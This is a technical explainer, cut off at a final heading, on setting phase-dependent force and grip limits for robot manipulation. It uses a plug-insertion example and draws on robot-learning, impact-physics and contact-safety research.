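# Force limits that change with manipulation phase: approach, grasp, insertion, transport and placement

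## Why one force limit does not fit a whole manipulation task

In robotic manipulation, a machine picks up objects, fits them together, carries them and sets them down, all of which involve contact forces. A force limit caps how hard the robot may press. When the robot exceeds the limit, its controller may back off, a monitor may stop the run, or a training procedure may penalize the control program. Engineers set these limits to protect the part, the robot or a person nearby, and they often use one limit for the whole task. A single limit is easy to check, but the force a task needs can change twentyfold within a few seconds.

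### One task, five phases

An arm with a two-fingered gripper works at an assembly bench. It picks up a 0.1 kg plug, pushes it into a small plastic housing, carries the 0.3 kg assembled unit to a tray and sets it down. All the figures for this example arm are plausible round numbers, not measurements. One newton (N) is about the weight of a 100-gram object, so the plug weighs roughly 1 N and the assembled unit roughly 3 N.

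The task has five phases. A phase is a part of the task during which the robot's contacts and force limits should stay the same.

During the *approach*, the open hand moves to the plug, which stands in a holder beside the housing. The hand should touch nothing, so the contact force should be zero. The housing's side walls and rim are thin, and a 10 N knock from a passing fingertip can crack them.

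In the *grasp*, the fingers close on the plug and pull it out of the holder. They have to squeeze, but the arm should push on the holder with little more than a newton or two. Moving the plug the few centimetres to the housing is then a second, short approach, with the same fragile walls in the way.

*Insertion* takes a hard push, with 20 N along the plug's axis needed to seat it against the resistance of the contacts inside the opening. The housing survives this because the load runs straight down through the plug into a thick base with a fixture underneath, so the thin walls carry almost none of it.

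During *transport*, the fingers lift the whole unit by the plug. The hand now bears 3 N of weight, slightly more or less when the arm speeds up or brakes, and again it should touch nothing around it. During *placement*, the arm lowers the unit onto the tray, which takes over the 3 N load, and the fingers open. A few newtons of extra force are enough to confirm that the unit has landed.

### Contact force, grip force and the wrist sensor

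Contact force is the force that the hand, or the object in it, exerts on the surroundings. Robots often measure it with a sensor mounted between the end of the arm and the gripper. The sensor measures a wrench, which consists of three forces and three torques (twisting loads) at one point. A force that acts some distance from the sensor also twists it. If the tip of the plug sits 0.15 m below the sensor and catches the rim with 10 N of sideways force, the sensor registers the 10 N and a torque of 1.5 newton-metres.

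Software must correct the raw force reading before comparing it with a limit. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 53 robot-learning methods that use force or touch, describes the usual steps: removing the sensor's bias, converting the reading to a consistent coordinate frame, and compensating for gravity and payload. In the plug task, the payload changes twice, from nothing to 0.1 kg and then to 0.3 kg. If the software still subtracts the weight of 0.1 kg once the whole unit is in the air, it will report a 2 N contact force that does not exist.

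No correction to the sensor reading can locate the contact. Shan and colleagues note that a single wrench generally does not show where on the tool the contact is, and that a wrist sensor may miss a collision further up the arm. A reading of 10 N can therefore come from a plug entering its opening or from a finger pressing on the wall beside it.

Grip force, the squeeze between the fingers, is a separate quantity. The two fingers push on the plug in opposite directions and the pushes cancel, so almost none of the force reaches the wrist. *OmniUMI* (2026), a system for recording human demonstrations together with their forces, classes grip force as internal and separates it from external force. *Tacinf* (2026), a touch-sensing system for robot grippers, likewise separates a squeeze signal from the wrench the robot applies to its surroundings.

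A grip can be too loose or too tight. The test tasks in *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (2026) include an empty soda can, which slips if the robot holds it loosely and stays dented if the robot squeezes too hard. They also include a plug, which the gripper must hold firmly enough that it does not slip during insertion. The grip force needed to prevent slipping depends on friction. If the coefficient of friction between finger and plug is 0.5, two fingers that each press with force F can resist a load of at most 2 × 0.5 × F = F. Without any safety margin, each finger must then press with about 1 N to lift the plug, 3 N to carry the finished unit, and 20 N to withstand the 20 N push of insertion.

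So the right grip force changes with the phase too. *VisForce* (2026) gives a robot hand its desired force as an input. In one task, the hand holds a single peg with low force, so the peg slips between the fingers and swings upright. The hand then tightens its grip to push the peg into a hole with 1 mm of clearance.

### How a commanded position becomes a force

Many robots receive position commands, which determine the force indirectly. Under impedance control, the controller makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected the hand to its commanded position. Shan and colleagues give the full form, which also includes a mass. Once the hand is at rest, the force is the spring's stiffness times the remaining distance to the commanded position. With a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre, a command 20 mm beyond the point where the plug stops produces the 20 N for insertion. During the approach,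 a 10 mm error in the estimated position of the housing can put the command 10 mm inside its wall, so the arm presses on the wall with 10 N. It may hit harder than that at first because it is moving. Lowering the stiffness reduces the resting force on the wall, but it also reduces the insertion force by the same proportion.

In much current research, the commanded positions come from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. *VLSA* (2025) describes a pipeline in which the model encodes the images and words, fuses the two, and decodes the result into actions. This pipeline does not include force. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing VLAs typically output positions and do not adapt them to force, so they keep issuing position commands when the hand meets unexpected resistance.

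Developers can train a policy to respect a limit. In reinforcement learning the policy makes many attempts, each time step earns it a reward, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the safety cost, which the training procedure charges at each time step for breaking a limit and keeps apart from the reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) states the problem in a form that has changed little since:

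maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at time step t, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. E is the average over attempts, and d is the budget, the most cost the policy may accumulate on average. A task with several kinds of harm can have several costs, each with its own budget.

Keeping reward and cost separate means the designer doesn't have to guess how much reward to subtract for each newton of excess force. The standard method, described in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and updates the weight according to how far the policy exceeds its cost limit. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) cites SafeVLA, a 2025 method, as an example of training a VLA this way.

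The budget limits only the average cost, though, so a policy can stay within it and still occasionally hit something hard. *ShieldVLA* (2026), which proposes an alternative, says that such soft penalties often fail to prevent some violations or make the policy too cautious. Either way, training can't make up for a poorly chosen force limit, because that limit determines when the policy incurs a cost.

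### No single number works

Suppose the engineer sets one limit for the whole plug task. A 30 N limit allows more than enough force for the insertion, but it also allows the 10 N knock that cracks the housing. An 8 N limit trips on the knock, but it also stops the insertion at less than half the force it needs. A 15 N limit is worse than either because it allows the knock and still blocks the insertion.

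One force limit can serve a whole task only if the largest force any phase needs is smaller than the smallest force that does harm in any phase. Many tasks meet this condition, probably including stacking wooden blocks with an arm. The plug task does not, because its limit would have to be both at least 20 and below 10.

A single limit causes the same problem in training. Suppose the safety cost is 1 for every time step above the limit, at 20 steps per second, with a budget of 2 per attempt and no discounting. If the limit is 8 N and the push exceeds it for one second, each completed insertion adds 20 to the safety cost. A policy that stays within its budget can then complete only about one insertion in ten and has to stop short in the other attempts. If the limit is 30 N, cracking the housing adds nothing to the safety cost, so the safety cost does not train the policy to avoid it.

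A compliance score has the same weakness, because it depends on the threshold as well as the contact. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) compares insertion policies at eleven force limits. If a policy doesn't receive the limit as an input, raising the limit can improve its score without changing how it pushes.

Limiting force by direction does not remove the need for phases. An engineer could allow 20 N along the axis of the plug and 8 N sideways, which helps with side walls. But a fingertip that comes down on the rim during the approach also pushes along the axis, so the 20 N limit applies there too.

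Setting a separate force limit for each pair of touching bodies, such as plug and housing or finger and housing, works better than using one limit throughout. A simulator can apply such limits because it tracks which bodies touch, but a wrist sensor alone cannot identify them. Even knowing the pair does not show whether the contact is intended, since the plug should touch the housing during insertion but not land on its rim. A slow approach softens the first impact, but an arm under impedance control whose commanded position stays inside the wall still ends up pressing on it with the same 10 N.

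Even so, 2026 papers commonly set one force limit for a whole task. Zhang and colleagues apply a 30 N limit to all eight of their simulated tasks, from inserting a peg to closing a microwave, to prevent damage to the objects or the robot. *PAC-ACT* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 N as the ceiling for safe contact between a probe and a rubber-and-metal part. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates household and tabletop tasks against a 200 N limit, taken from a standard meant to protect people who work beside robots.

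These three limits guard against different harms, and nobody proposed them for a thin-walled housing. A single limit is defensible when a robot makes essentially one kind of contact, as the probe does. But all three limits would allow the 10 N knock. A plausible reason single limits drift upwards is that whoever sets a limit too tight sees the task fail at once, while a limit that is too loose shows up only as damage, which a count of completed tasks leaves out.

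The alternative is to set separate limits for each phase, which raises three questions. One is where each phase begins and ends. *PhaForce* (2026), a method that schedules force feedback by phase, defines the phases separately for each task. Its insertion task has the phases approach, search, recovery, insert and done. Its wiping task has pick, approach, wiping and done, of which only wiping depends critically on force.

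Each phase needs a minimum force as well as a maximum, because a plug slips if the fingers hold it too loosely and never seats if the arm pushes it too gently. This range, called a force band, sets the lowest and highest force or torque that the robot may apply at a named contact and in a named direction. A single phase may need several bands. *Contact Harness* (2026), in which a vision-language model operates a robot from written task instructions, splits insertion into steps and sets a soft limit of 10 N while the robot is still searching for the hole with the peg.

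Changing the force limit by phase requires knowing which phase a learned policy is in. A hand-written program can signal when it starts the insertion, but a VLA usually outputs movements without phase labels, so something else has to infer the phase. *FR-VLA* (2026), a VLA with a built-in estimate of its own contact phase, makes most of its phase errors near the start and end of contact, which is when the limit has to change.

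## Dividing the task into phases and naming the contacts each permits

The names of the five phases describe the plug task only loosely, and an engineer who wants to give each phase its own force limit needs to know exactly when one ends and the next begins. A phase boundary should fall wherever the set of intended contacts changes, which happens when the fingers meet the plug, when the plug leaves its holder, when its tip lands on the housing, when the finished unit rises off the fixture and when it touches down on the tray. Each of these events changes which objects can press on each other, so it can also change which forces are harmful. A force or touch sensor can also detect most of these events, but it can't detect a boundary such as "halfway to the housing".

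### Contact events in human and robotic grasping

The idea of dividing a task into phases comes from research on how people handle objects. Physiologists divide picking something up and putting it back into six phases: reach, load, lift, hold, replace and unload. The reach ends when the fingers touch the object. The load phase, in which the fingers squeeze and pull upwards, ends when the object leaves the table. The replace phase ends when the object touches the table again, and the unload phase ends when the fingers let go. Recordings from single nerve fibres show distinct bursts of signals from the fingertips at these four events.

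People also predict when each event will happen. If an object is lighter than expected, it leaves the table early, and a correction starts about a tenth of a second later. If it is heavier than expected, it doesn't lift off on time, and the fingers slowly increase their force until it does. An expected contact event that doesn't happen is therefore also informative. For example, a gripper that has closed all the way without touching anything has missed the plug.

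In *Human-Inspired Robotic Grasp Control With Tactile Sensing* (2011), Romano, Hsiao and colleagues built a controller on this pattern for a two-fingered gripper that picks up and sets down unfamiliar objects. It has six states (Close, Load, Lift and Hold, Replace, Unload, Open), and touch events trigger the changes between them. According to the software's documentation on the ROS (Robot Operating System) Wiki, the gripper by default closes at 2 cm per second until both fingertips register contact, defined as either a force of 1.2 N or a rapid fluctuation of more than 0.1 N. To release an object, the gripper can wait until the object bumps against something and then open.

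Romano and colleagues treat lifting and holding as one state, but the physiologists separate them when the object nears its intended height. No contact begins or ends at that point, so a single state makes more sense for force limits. *Detecting Grasp Phases and Adaption of Object-Hand Interaction Forces* (Weiner, Hundhausen and colleagues) applies the same approach to a soft humanoid hand, which uses sensors in each finger to detect the phase and adapt its forces.

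### Manipulation primitives

Industrial assembly has a related building block, the manipulation primitive. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann et al., 2025) uses the definition from Finkemeyer et al. (2005), in which a primitive consists of a force or position controller for each direction of movement and rotation, a tool command, and a sensor-based stop condition. To push the plug in, one controller would regulate the force along the plug's axis while the others held its position sideways. The tool command would keep the gripper closed, and the primitive would stop when the plug reached the depth at which it is fully in.

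In *Learning Sequences of Manipulation Primitives for Robotic Assembly* (2020), the stop condition returns success, failure or continue. The failure result is useful in a tight insertion because it lets the robot stop when the plug jams.

Engineers join primitives into a manipulation primitive net, a state machine in which each stop condition triggers a switch to another primitive. The net can contain loops. For example, Stranghöner and colleagues' net for inserting connectors includes a primitive that returns the robot to the start for its next attempt.

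A primitive specifies the action the robot should perform, while a phase specifies the contacts and forces it is allowed, so their boundaries need not coincide. For example, an arm searching for the opening might slide the plug in a straight line and then in a spiral. These are two primitives but one phase, because the same tip rests on the same housing under the same limits throughout. The distinction matters for learned policies because a VLA usually has no primitives, yet its force limits still have to change with the phase.

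### How many phases

In the five-phase list, insertion runs from first touch until the plug is fully seated, which is too broad for a single force limit. The plug needs 20 N only near the end. A 20 N limit that starts at first touch would also permit that force while the tip is resting on the fragile rim.

Insertion needs three phases. During *search*, the tip of the plug slides across the top of the housing until it reaches the opening. During *insert*, the plug slides down between the walls. During *seat*, it pushes past the electrical contacts at the bottom.

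The directions in which force corrections are useful also change between phases. During search, *PhaForce* applies its fast force corrections sideways and in rotation about the plug's axis. During insertion, it replaces the sideways corrections with corrections along the axis, since a sideways movement that helps to find the hole could wedge the plug once it is in. Seating needs its own phase partly because a plug can look fully inserted when it isn't. *PhaForce* counts a partial insertion as a failure, and the connectors that Stranghöner and colleagues used have a final snap-in stage.

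When the plug sticks badly or the force jumps, the arm has to back out and try again. *PhaForce* treats this as a separate recovery phase, which many successful attempts never enter. Recovery needs its own limits because the arm now pulls instead of pushing. The seating limits would still let it press down on a jammed plug with 20 N, and a hard upward pull could drag the housing out of its fixture. Retreat needs a row too, because the fingers are still beside the plug after they open, and moving sideways then can knock the unit over.

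Splitting the task into more phases adds boundaries, and each boundary is another place to get the phase wrong. Suppose an attempt at the plug task lasts 15 seconds, or 300 time steps at 20 steps per second, and a phase detector mislabels three steps around each boundary. The original list has five boundaries, counting the second approach, so 15 steps are mislabeled. A list with eleven phases in a normal run has ten boundaries, so 30 steps are mislabeled, a tenth of the attempt. The three-step figure is invented, but FR-VLA's errors do cluster near the start and end of contact, so extra boundaries probably do lead to more errors.

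A workable rule is to split a phase only when a contact allowed in one part would be harmful in another, or when the parts need different force limits. Very short phases are also questionable. A phase that lasts a tenth of a second covers only two time steps, so the robot may leave it before the detector recognises it.

The rule also justifies some boundaries where the contacts stay the same. When the unit lands on the tray, the fingers must keep their grip until the tray carries the weight, then reduce the grip force to zero. The same surfaces touch before and after the tray takes the weight, but the lowest permitted grip force changes, so placement and release are separate phases.

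### Permitted contacts and transition gates

Even with a force limit for each phase, a finger could crack the housing wall during seating while the total force stayed below 20 N. Each phase therefore needs a list of the pairs of surfaces that may touch, and any pair not on the list is forbidden. The list should name specific parts where the difference matters. For example, "plug and opening" is a safer entry than "robot and housing", which would also allow a finger to touch the wall.

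The list of permitted contacts has to account for what the gripper is holding, because a plug can hit things once it is grasped. The controller in *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) moves through the states close, hold and lift. At the start of the lift, it switches the object's clearance constraints so that they keep the object away from nearby surfaces and obstacles.

Permission for a contact has to start slightly before the robot makes the contact and end slightly after the robot breaks it. If permission for the plug to touch the housing began at the moment of contact, the first touch would break the rules of the previous phase.

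A transition gate is a condition that must hold before the controller accepts a change of phase. Until then, the old limits stay in force. Gates matter most when the next phase has looser limits, because a gate that opens too early permits 20 N on a rim that can't withstand it. Opening late usually only delays the task. An engineer can therefore reasonably require stronger evidence to raise a limit than to lower it.

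Sensor readings near a threshold can also make a controller switch back and forth between two phases. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* prevents this with a gap between two thresholds, and it also keeps a single wrong touch reading from triggering a release. If the hand loses its hold, the controller goes back to closing and so attempts the grasp again. A gate's condition may never be met, so each phase needs a time limit after which the robot stops or enters recovery.

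### A humanoid robot that presses one button

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested permitted contacts and transition gates together. An operator in a virtual-reality headset controls the arms of a humanoid robot, which must operate one electrical switch without touching the one beside it. A filter checks the commands about 50 times a second against a model of the scene. It passes safe commands unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with the nearest command that satisfies its constraints. If it has no acceptable command ready, the arm holds still.

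On the real robot, a Unitree G1 with a rigid tool on its wrist, the filter had no phases. It exempted the whole target switch from its constraints and kept the tool 5 cm away from the neighbouring switch and the walls. In 12 attempts on unpowered switches, the operator worked the target switch 10 times and never worked the wrong one. Both failures came after the operator changed the target to the other switch, which the tool could not properly reach from where the robot stood.

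Liu and colleagues added the phases in simulation, where the robot uses its right index finger to press a guarded, spring-loaded button next to two buttons it must leave alone. The button triggers after 10 mm of travel and stops at 25 mm. The input requests each new phase, and the request stays pending until the gate's condition holds.

| Phase | Gate | Permitted contact | Main limits on motion |
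|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | For a new approach: previous retreat complete, with the finger more than 40 mm from the button | None | Stay 30 mm from the cabinet and target, 60 mm from the other buttons |
| Engage | Fingertip between 90 mm outside the button's face and 2 mm past it, at most 25 mm off centre, alignment at least 0.90 | Index fingertip pad on target button | At most 25 mm/s inwards, stopping 1 mm past the face; fingertip stays near the centre |
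| Actuate | Fingertip pad within 2 mm of the button and 15 mm of its centre in each sideways direction | Index fingertip pad on target button | At most 25 mm/s inwards, up to 25 mm of travel; fingertip stays near the centre |
| Retreat | On request; no distance given | Index fingertip pad on target button, until they separate | Outwards only, with sideways speed at most a quarter of outward speed |

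The engage gate can open while the finger is still 90 mm from the target button, so contact is already permitted when the finger reaches it. Once the gate opens, every other part of the right hand must stay at least 5 mm from the button and its guard.

The simulation compared four versions of the system on the same nine runs, which combined three kinds of operator input with three panel positions. One input was normal, one pivoted the finger so that other parts of the hand might touch something, and one added sideways and inward movement. A run counted as a safe completion if the robot pressed the button and withdrew without forbidden contact, instability or a timeout.

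| Version | Pressed and withdrew | Safe completion | Runs with forbidden contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9/9 | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| Contact with the whole target permitted | 9/9 | 6/9 | 3/9 |
| Fingertip-only permission, no direction limits | 6/9 | 6/9 | 1/9 |
| Fingertip-only permission and direction limits | 9/9 | 9/9 | 0/9 |

When the robot was permitted to touch any part of the target, it pressed the button every time, but in all three runs with the pivoting finger, the middle finger also pressed against the guard. The force on the guard peaked between 8.00 and 9.35 N, and the contact lasted more than five seconds. Counting button presses alone would not have revealed this contact.

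The version without direction limits failed on the same input for a different reason. In two panel positions, the filter found no movement that satisfied all its constraints, so the arm stopped. In the third, the fingertip never met the actuate gate. Another input added sideways and inward movement to test the direction limits. All three runs on it were safe with or without the limits, but the limits cut the fingertip's sideways travel from about 116 mm to about 48 mm.

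Each version had only nine runs, and the panel positions differed only slightly, so the evidence comes mainly from three kinds of input. The filter also had the simulator's exact geometry. A 5 mm clearance is of little use on a real robot whose estimate of the housing's position is off by 10 mm, and Liu and colleagues have not tried the fingertip permission or the direction limits on hardware. Still, the failure when contact with the whole target was permitted is easy to understand and would probably occur on a real robot with several fingers.

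In a further test, Liu and colleagues rotated the panel by 5° without updating the filter's map. The robot went through all four phases but never pressed the button, because the gates depended on the fingertip's position relative to the button and the map had the button in the wrong place. The error led only to a missed press here, but in the plug task, a gate that relied on position alone could allow 20 N of force with the plug in the wrong place. Any gate that raises a force limit should therefore also require physical evidence, such as a touch or a measured depth.

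The filter restricts motion and contact but doesn't limit how hard the permitted fingertip may press. Stopping the finger at the end of the button's travel restrains the force only indirectly, so a phase table also needs a maximum force for each permitted contact.

### The phase list for the plug task

The contact rule divides the plug task into twelve phases instead of five, with eleven for a normal run and one for recovery. The short second approach becomes *carry* because the fingers now hold a plug that can slip or hit the housing. Carry and transport both forbid contact with the surroundings, but they remain separate because the finished unit weighs three times as much as the plug and needs a firmer grip. The distances are illustrative and are for an opening 10 mm deep with electrical contacts that begin 6 mm down. The force columns are blank because the list of contacts does not determine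 how hard each one may press.

| Phase | Permitted contacts | Gate for entering the phase | Contact force (N) | Grip force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | None | Start of the task, gripper empty | | |
| Grasp | Fingers and plug; plug and holder | Open fingers on either side of the plug, within 5 mm of the planned grip | | |
| Carry | Fingers and plug | Both fingers register contact; plug 5 mm clear of the holder | | |
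| Search | Fingers and plug; plug tip and top of housing | Tip less than 5 mm above the housing, near the estimated opening | | |
| Insert | Fingers and plug; plug and walls of the opening | Tip 2 mm below the height of first touch; resistance to a gentle nudge on every side | | |
| Seat | As for insert, plus plug and electrical contacts | Tip 6 mm below the height of first touch | | |
| Lift | Fingers and plug; plug and housing; housing and fixture | Plug 10 mm deep; downward push ended | | |
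| Transport | Fingers and plug; plug and housing | Unit 5 mm clear of the fixture; wrist carries the extra 2 N | | |
| Placement | As for transport, plus housing and tray | Unit less than 10 mm above its place on the tray | | |
| Release | As for placement | Tray carries the unit's 3 N weight | | |
| Retreat | Fingers and plug until they separate; plug and housing; housing and tray | Fingers open; grip force zero | | |
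| Recovery | Fingers and plug; plug and housing; housing and fixture | Force spike, or no progress for half a second, during search, insert or seat | | |

The robot returns from recovery to the carry phase once the tip is clear of the housing. After three tries, it should stop and call for help.

The gate into the insert phase matters most because the force limits start to rise there. Depth alone is not enough to confirm that the plug has entered the hole. If the housing's position is off by 10 mm, the tip could slide off the outer edge and drop 2 mm beside the housing, which could be mistaken for entry. Nudging the plug sideways distinguishes the two cases, because a plug in the opening meets a wall in every direction, while one beside the housing meets a wall on only one side.

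## Setting the limits for approach, grasp, transport and placement

For each band in the force columns of the phase table, an engineer needs the minimum force sufficient for the task and the maximum that causes no harm. These two values usually come from different sources.

### Where the numbers come from

An engineer who knows the load can calculate the minimum grip force from its weight and the friction at the fingers. The force of a moving arm's impact depends largely on its speed. Physics is much less help in predicting when a plastic wall will crack.

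Part specifications can help set force limits, but they describe intended use. The data sheet for a plug and housing may give the force for pushing them together. It probably won't give the sideways force that the rim can take from a fingertip, because nobody is supposed to press there.

Breakage tests fill that gap. In the plug task, the engineer could press a fingertip against the rims of ten spare housings until each one cracks. Suppose the weakest cracks at 10 N. The next housing might be weaker still, so the engineer sets the limit at half that force, 5 N. The margin matters because ten housings are a small sample. Even if all ten survive 5 N, as many as 26% of the whole batch might still crack at that force (with 95% confidence). To lower that figure to 1%, about 300 housings would have to be tested without any cracking.

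Recorded demonstrations are the cheapest source, since many robot-learning projects already have them. Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO*, used them to set limits for ten simulated tasks in which a VLA picks up a grocery item and puts it down elsewhere. They replayed 50 demonstrations of each task, recorded the peak contact force in each, and applied this rule:

limit = the larger of 50 N and (99th percentile of the peaks + 10 N)

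The demonstrations themselves exceeded the flat 50 N limit in 92% of the butter runs and 22% of the tomato sauce runs, which was a good reason to abandon it. The overall violation rate was 45% with the flat limit and fell to 8.6% with the new rule.

Demonstrations contain needless force, which the rule then permits. The 99th percentile for butter was 250 N, so the limit became 260 N, roughly the weight of a 26 kg object. For cream cheese, the 99th percentile was 28 N, and it's hard to see why butter would need nine times as much. With 50 demonstrations, the 99th percentile also falls between the two highest peaks, so a couple of rough runs can set the limit for the whole task.

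The rule has other problems for a task like the plug. Its limit never goes below 50 N, five times the force that cracks the housing. It sets one limit for the whole task, based on the largest force at any single contact in the simulator, so the same limit applies to a finger squeezing the packet and the packet hitting the table. Singh and colleagues list a butter limit of 323 N for a second VLA and attribute the increase partly to that model's more forceful grasp. The limit doesn't measure harm if it rises because a policy is rougher.

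Needless force also occurs outside simulation. The demonstrations for *PhaForce* averaged 18.7 N, while its designers chose a target of 12 N. Demonstrations are more useful for setting the lower end of the band, because the gentlest successful run shows that the task can succeed with no more force than that. The upper end should come from a specification or a breakage test. If the least force that works exceeds the force that does damage, no limit will help, and the engineer has to change the fingers, the fixture or the part.

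### Approach: a force limit that is really a speed limit

During the approach, the upper limit matters only if the fingers hit something by mistake. To work out how hard they would hit, treat the moving arm as a mass m and the housing wall as a spring of stiffness k. The arm arrives at speed v with kinetic energy ½mv². When the wall has stopped it, all that energy is in the spring, which stores F²/(2k) when it pushes back with force F. Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

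F = v √(km)

With an illustrative effective mass of 2 kg and an illustrative stiffness of 10,000 N per metre, the peak force is about 14 N at 0.1 m per second and about 35 N at 0.25 m per second. Either would crack the housing. To stay under 5 N, the hand must move no faster than 35 mm per second.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the same relation for a robot that hits a person. Their general version lets the struck body recoil and replaces m with the reduced mass, m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂). The simpler formula above assumes the struck body is clamped, so it is the right one for a housing held in a fixture. If the same 0.2 kg housing stood loose on a slippery bench, a collision at 0.1 m per second would produce only about 4 N.

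The effective mass is not the weight of the arm. It is the inertia that the arm presents at the point of contact, and it changes with the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. The usual approximation in safety standards is half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload. For an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and an empty hand, that gives 10 kg, and the peak at 0.1 m per second rises from 14 to 32 N. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this approximation was often too cautious but missed hazards in some poses. A more exact value comes from the arm's dynamic model:

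m = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here u is the direction of impact, M is the arm's inertia matrix at its joints, and J relates joint speeds to the speed of the contact point. The engineer should calculate it for the poses in which the hand passes the housing.

A force monitor can't replace the speed limit, because the peak comes too soon. The force peaks after a quarter of one oscillation, (π/2)√(m/k), which is 22 milliseconds in this example at any speed. A policy that runs at 20 steps per second takes a reading every 50 milliseconds, so the whole rise can fall between two readings. Faster monitoring only partly solves this. Mohammad, Habich and colleagues (2025), in *SafePR*, tested a light robot that detected and ended 72 collisions and clamping contacts at speeds of up to 1.5 m per second, taking between 25 and 275 milliseconds each time. Even the quickest of those reactions would come after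 the first peak on the plug task, although it would still cut short the steady push that follows.

A speed of 35 mm per second is impractical for the whole movement, since 40 cm would take more than 11 seconds. The arm can move faster through open space and slow down near fragile parts. If the estimated position of the housing can be off by 10 mm, the slow zone has to extend more than 10 mm from that estimate. A 20 mm zone takes about 0.6 seconds to cross. A rubber fingertip pad that cuts the combined stiffness to a quarter also halves the peak force at a given speed, so the hand can move twice as fast for the same limit.

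### Grasp and transport: a band with two sides

Once the fingers hold something, the load sets a least grip force. When the hand accelerates upwards, the load is the object's weight plus the force needed to accelerate it, so with a coefficient of friction μ each finger must press with at least

F = m(g + a) / (2μ)

For the 0.3 kg unit, with an upward acceleration of 5 m/s² and a friction coefficient of 0.5, this comes to about 4.4 N, compared with 3 N when the unit is still. Braking during descent is also an upward acceleration, so the unit can slip at the end of a fast descent even without a collision.

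The friction coefficient is the least certain number in the formula. *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction*, a paper on prosthetic hands, notes that grip stability depends on surface roughness and on any lubricant between the surfaces. If a film of oil lowers the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.3, the minimum grip force rises from 4.4 to 7.4 N.

People deal with this uncertainty by gripping harder than necessary. *Assessment of Hand Function Through the Coordination of Contact Forces* defines the safety margin as the grip force a person uses minus the least force that prevents slipping. *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects* measured grip force on objects weighing 6 to 200 grams. With a smooth rayon surface, people held the 200-gram object with an average of 2.68 N, about 1.4 times its weight, and the 6-gram object with 0.18 N, about three times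 its weight. They gripped less hard when the surface was rougher, using 1.37 N and 0.13 N with sandpaper.

Robots probably need a relatively larger margin for light objects as well, because sensor errors and small jolts don't shrink with the object's weight. In the plug task, a 50% margin raises the minimum grip force for transport from 4.4 N to about 7 N. For the plug alone, the formula gives 1.5 N. The same margin would raise this to only 2.2 N, and 4 N is a more sensible minimum.

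The upper limit on grip force is set to avoid crushing the part. Suppose the weakest plug dents in a test when each finger presses with 40 N, and the engineer sets the limit at 30 N. The grip band for transport is then 7 to 30 N. The upper limit must also be high enough for insertion, which needs a much firmer grip than carrying does.

A drop should count as a violation, just as a crushed plug does. If the unit falls 30 cm, it lands at about 2.4 m per second. With the same stiffness of 10,000 N per metre, the impact formula gives a peak of roughly 130 N, far more than any force the arm produces in the plug task. A monitor that checks only for excess force at the wrist would record no violation, because the load on the wrist decreases when the unit falls.

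### Closing the fingers without overshooting

Grip force can leave the band even when its target is inside it. Tan, Xie and Correll (2026), in *Characterization, Analytical Planning, and Hybrid Force Control for the Inspire RH56DFX Hand*, drove one finger of a commercial robot hand into a rigid cube at different speeds and force settings, with 20 trials for each combination. At high speed, the force overshot its limit by as much as 1,618%. The finger keeps moving at full speed during the hand's 66-millisecond delay between command and sensor response.

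The extra force is approximately stiffness times speed times delay. Fingers closing at 20 mm per second travel another 1.3 mm after contact, which adds 13 N if the plug and fingertips have a combined stiffness of 10,000 N per metre. With a 10 N target, the force then peaks at 23 N, which is acceptable. At 50 mm per second the peak would be 43 N, enough to dent the plug.

Tan and colleagues limited the force overshoot by closing the fingers quickly until shortly before the expected contact and then continuing at 2.5% of the top speed setting. The overshoot was close to that of a finger that moved slowly all the way, but the grasp took much less time. On everyday objects, including an egg and a raspberry, the force still rose about 60% above its target before it settled. The force limit therefore has to apply to the peak, and the target has to be well below that limit.

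### Grip targets that change with the stage

*VisForce* is a rare example of a learned policy with published grip-force targets for each stage of a task. The thumb's target is 1.2 N for pouring from a bottle and drops to 0.6 N for putting the empty bottle down. In the peg task, the target for each finger rises from 0.13 N, which lets the peg swing upright, to 0.4 N for the insertion. A person specifies the current stage, so these experiments don't test whether a robot can choose the right target by itself.

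The researchers also set a lower and an upper force for an egg, choosing 0.12 N so that it would slip and 1.0 N so that it would break. They used 0.4 N as the appropriate force, and at that setting the robot lifted the egg without dropping or damaging it in 70% of attempts.

The paper gives all these values in newtons, but that unit may not be accurate, because the values are readings from the hand's actuators and the paper describes no calibration. The closely related hand that Tan and colleagues studied reports force as a unitless number from 0 to 1,000, and in their calibration a reading of 500 means about 3.3 N at the index finger and 6.6 N at the thumb. MyBotShop's *Inspire Robots Dexterous Hand RH56F1*, a reseller's page for the hand used in *VisForce*, lists a force resolution of 0.1 N, so targets of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.15 N would be practically indistinguishable.

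The egg is another clue, because an eggshell usually withstands tens of newtons between flat plates, so fingertips pressing with 1 N each shouldn't break it. The scale of the force arrows that *VisForce* draws on its camera images suggests the same thing. If its simulator measures length in metres, as is usual, a force of 1 N would appear as an arrow 0.1 mm long, too short to see, while raw readings in the hundreds would produce arrows several centimetres long.

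The published grip targets show that a policy can follow different targets at different stages, but the numbers are best treated as settings for that particular hand and not copied into a phase table for another gripper.

### Subtracting the payload

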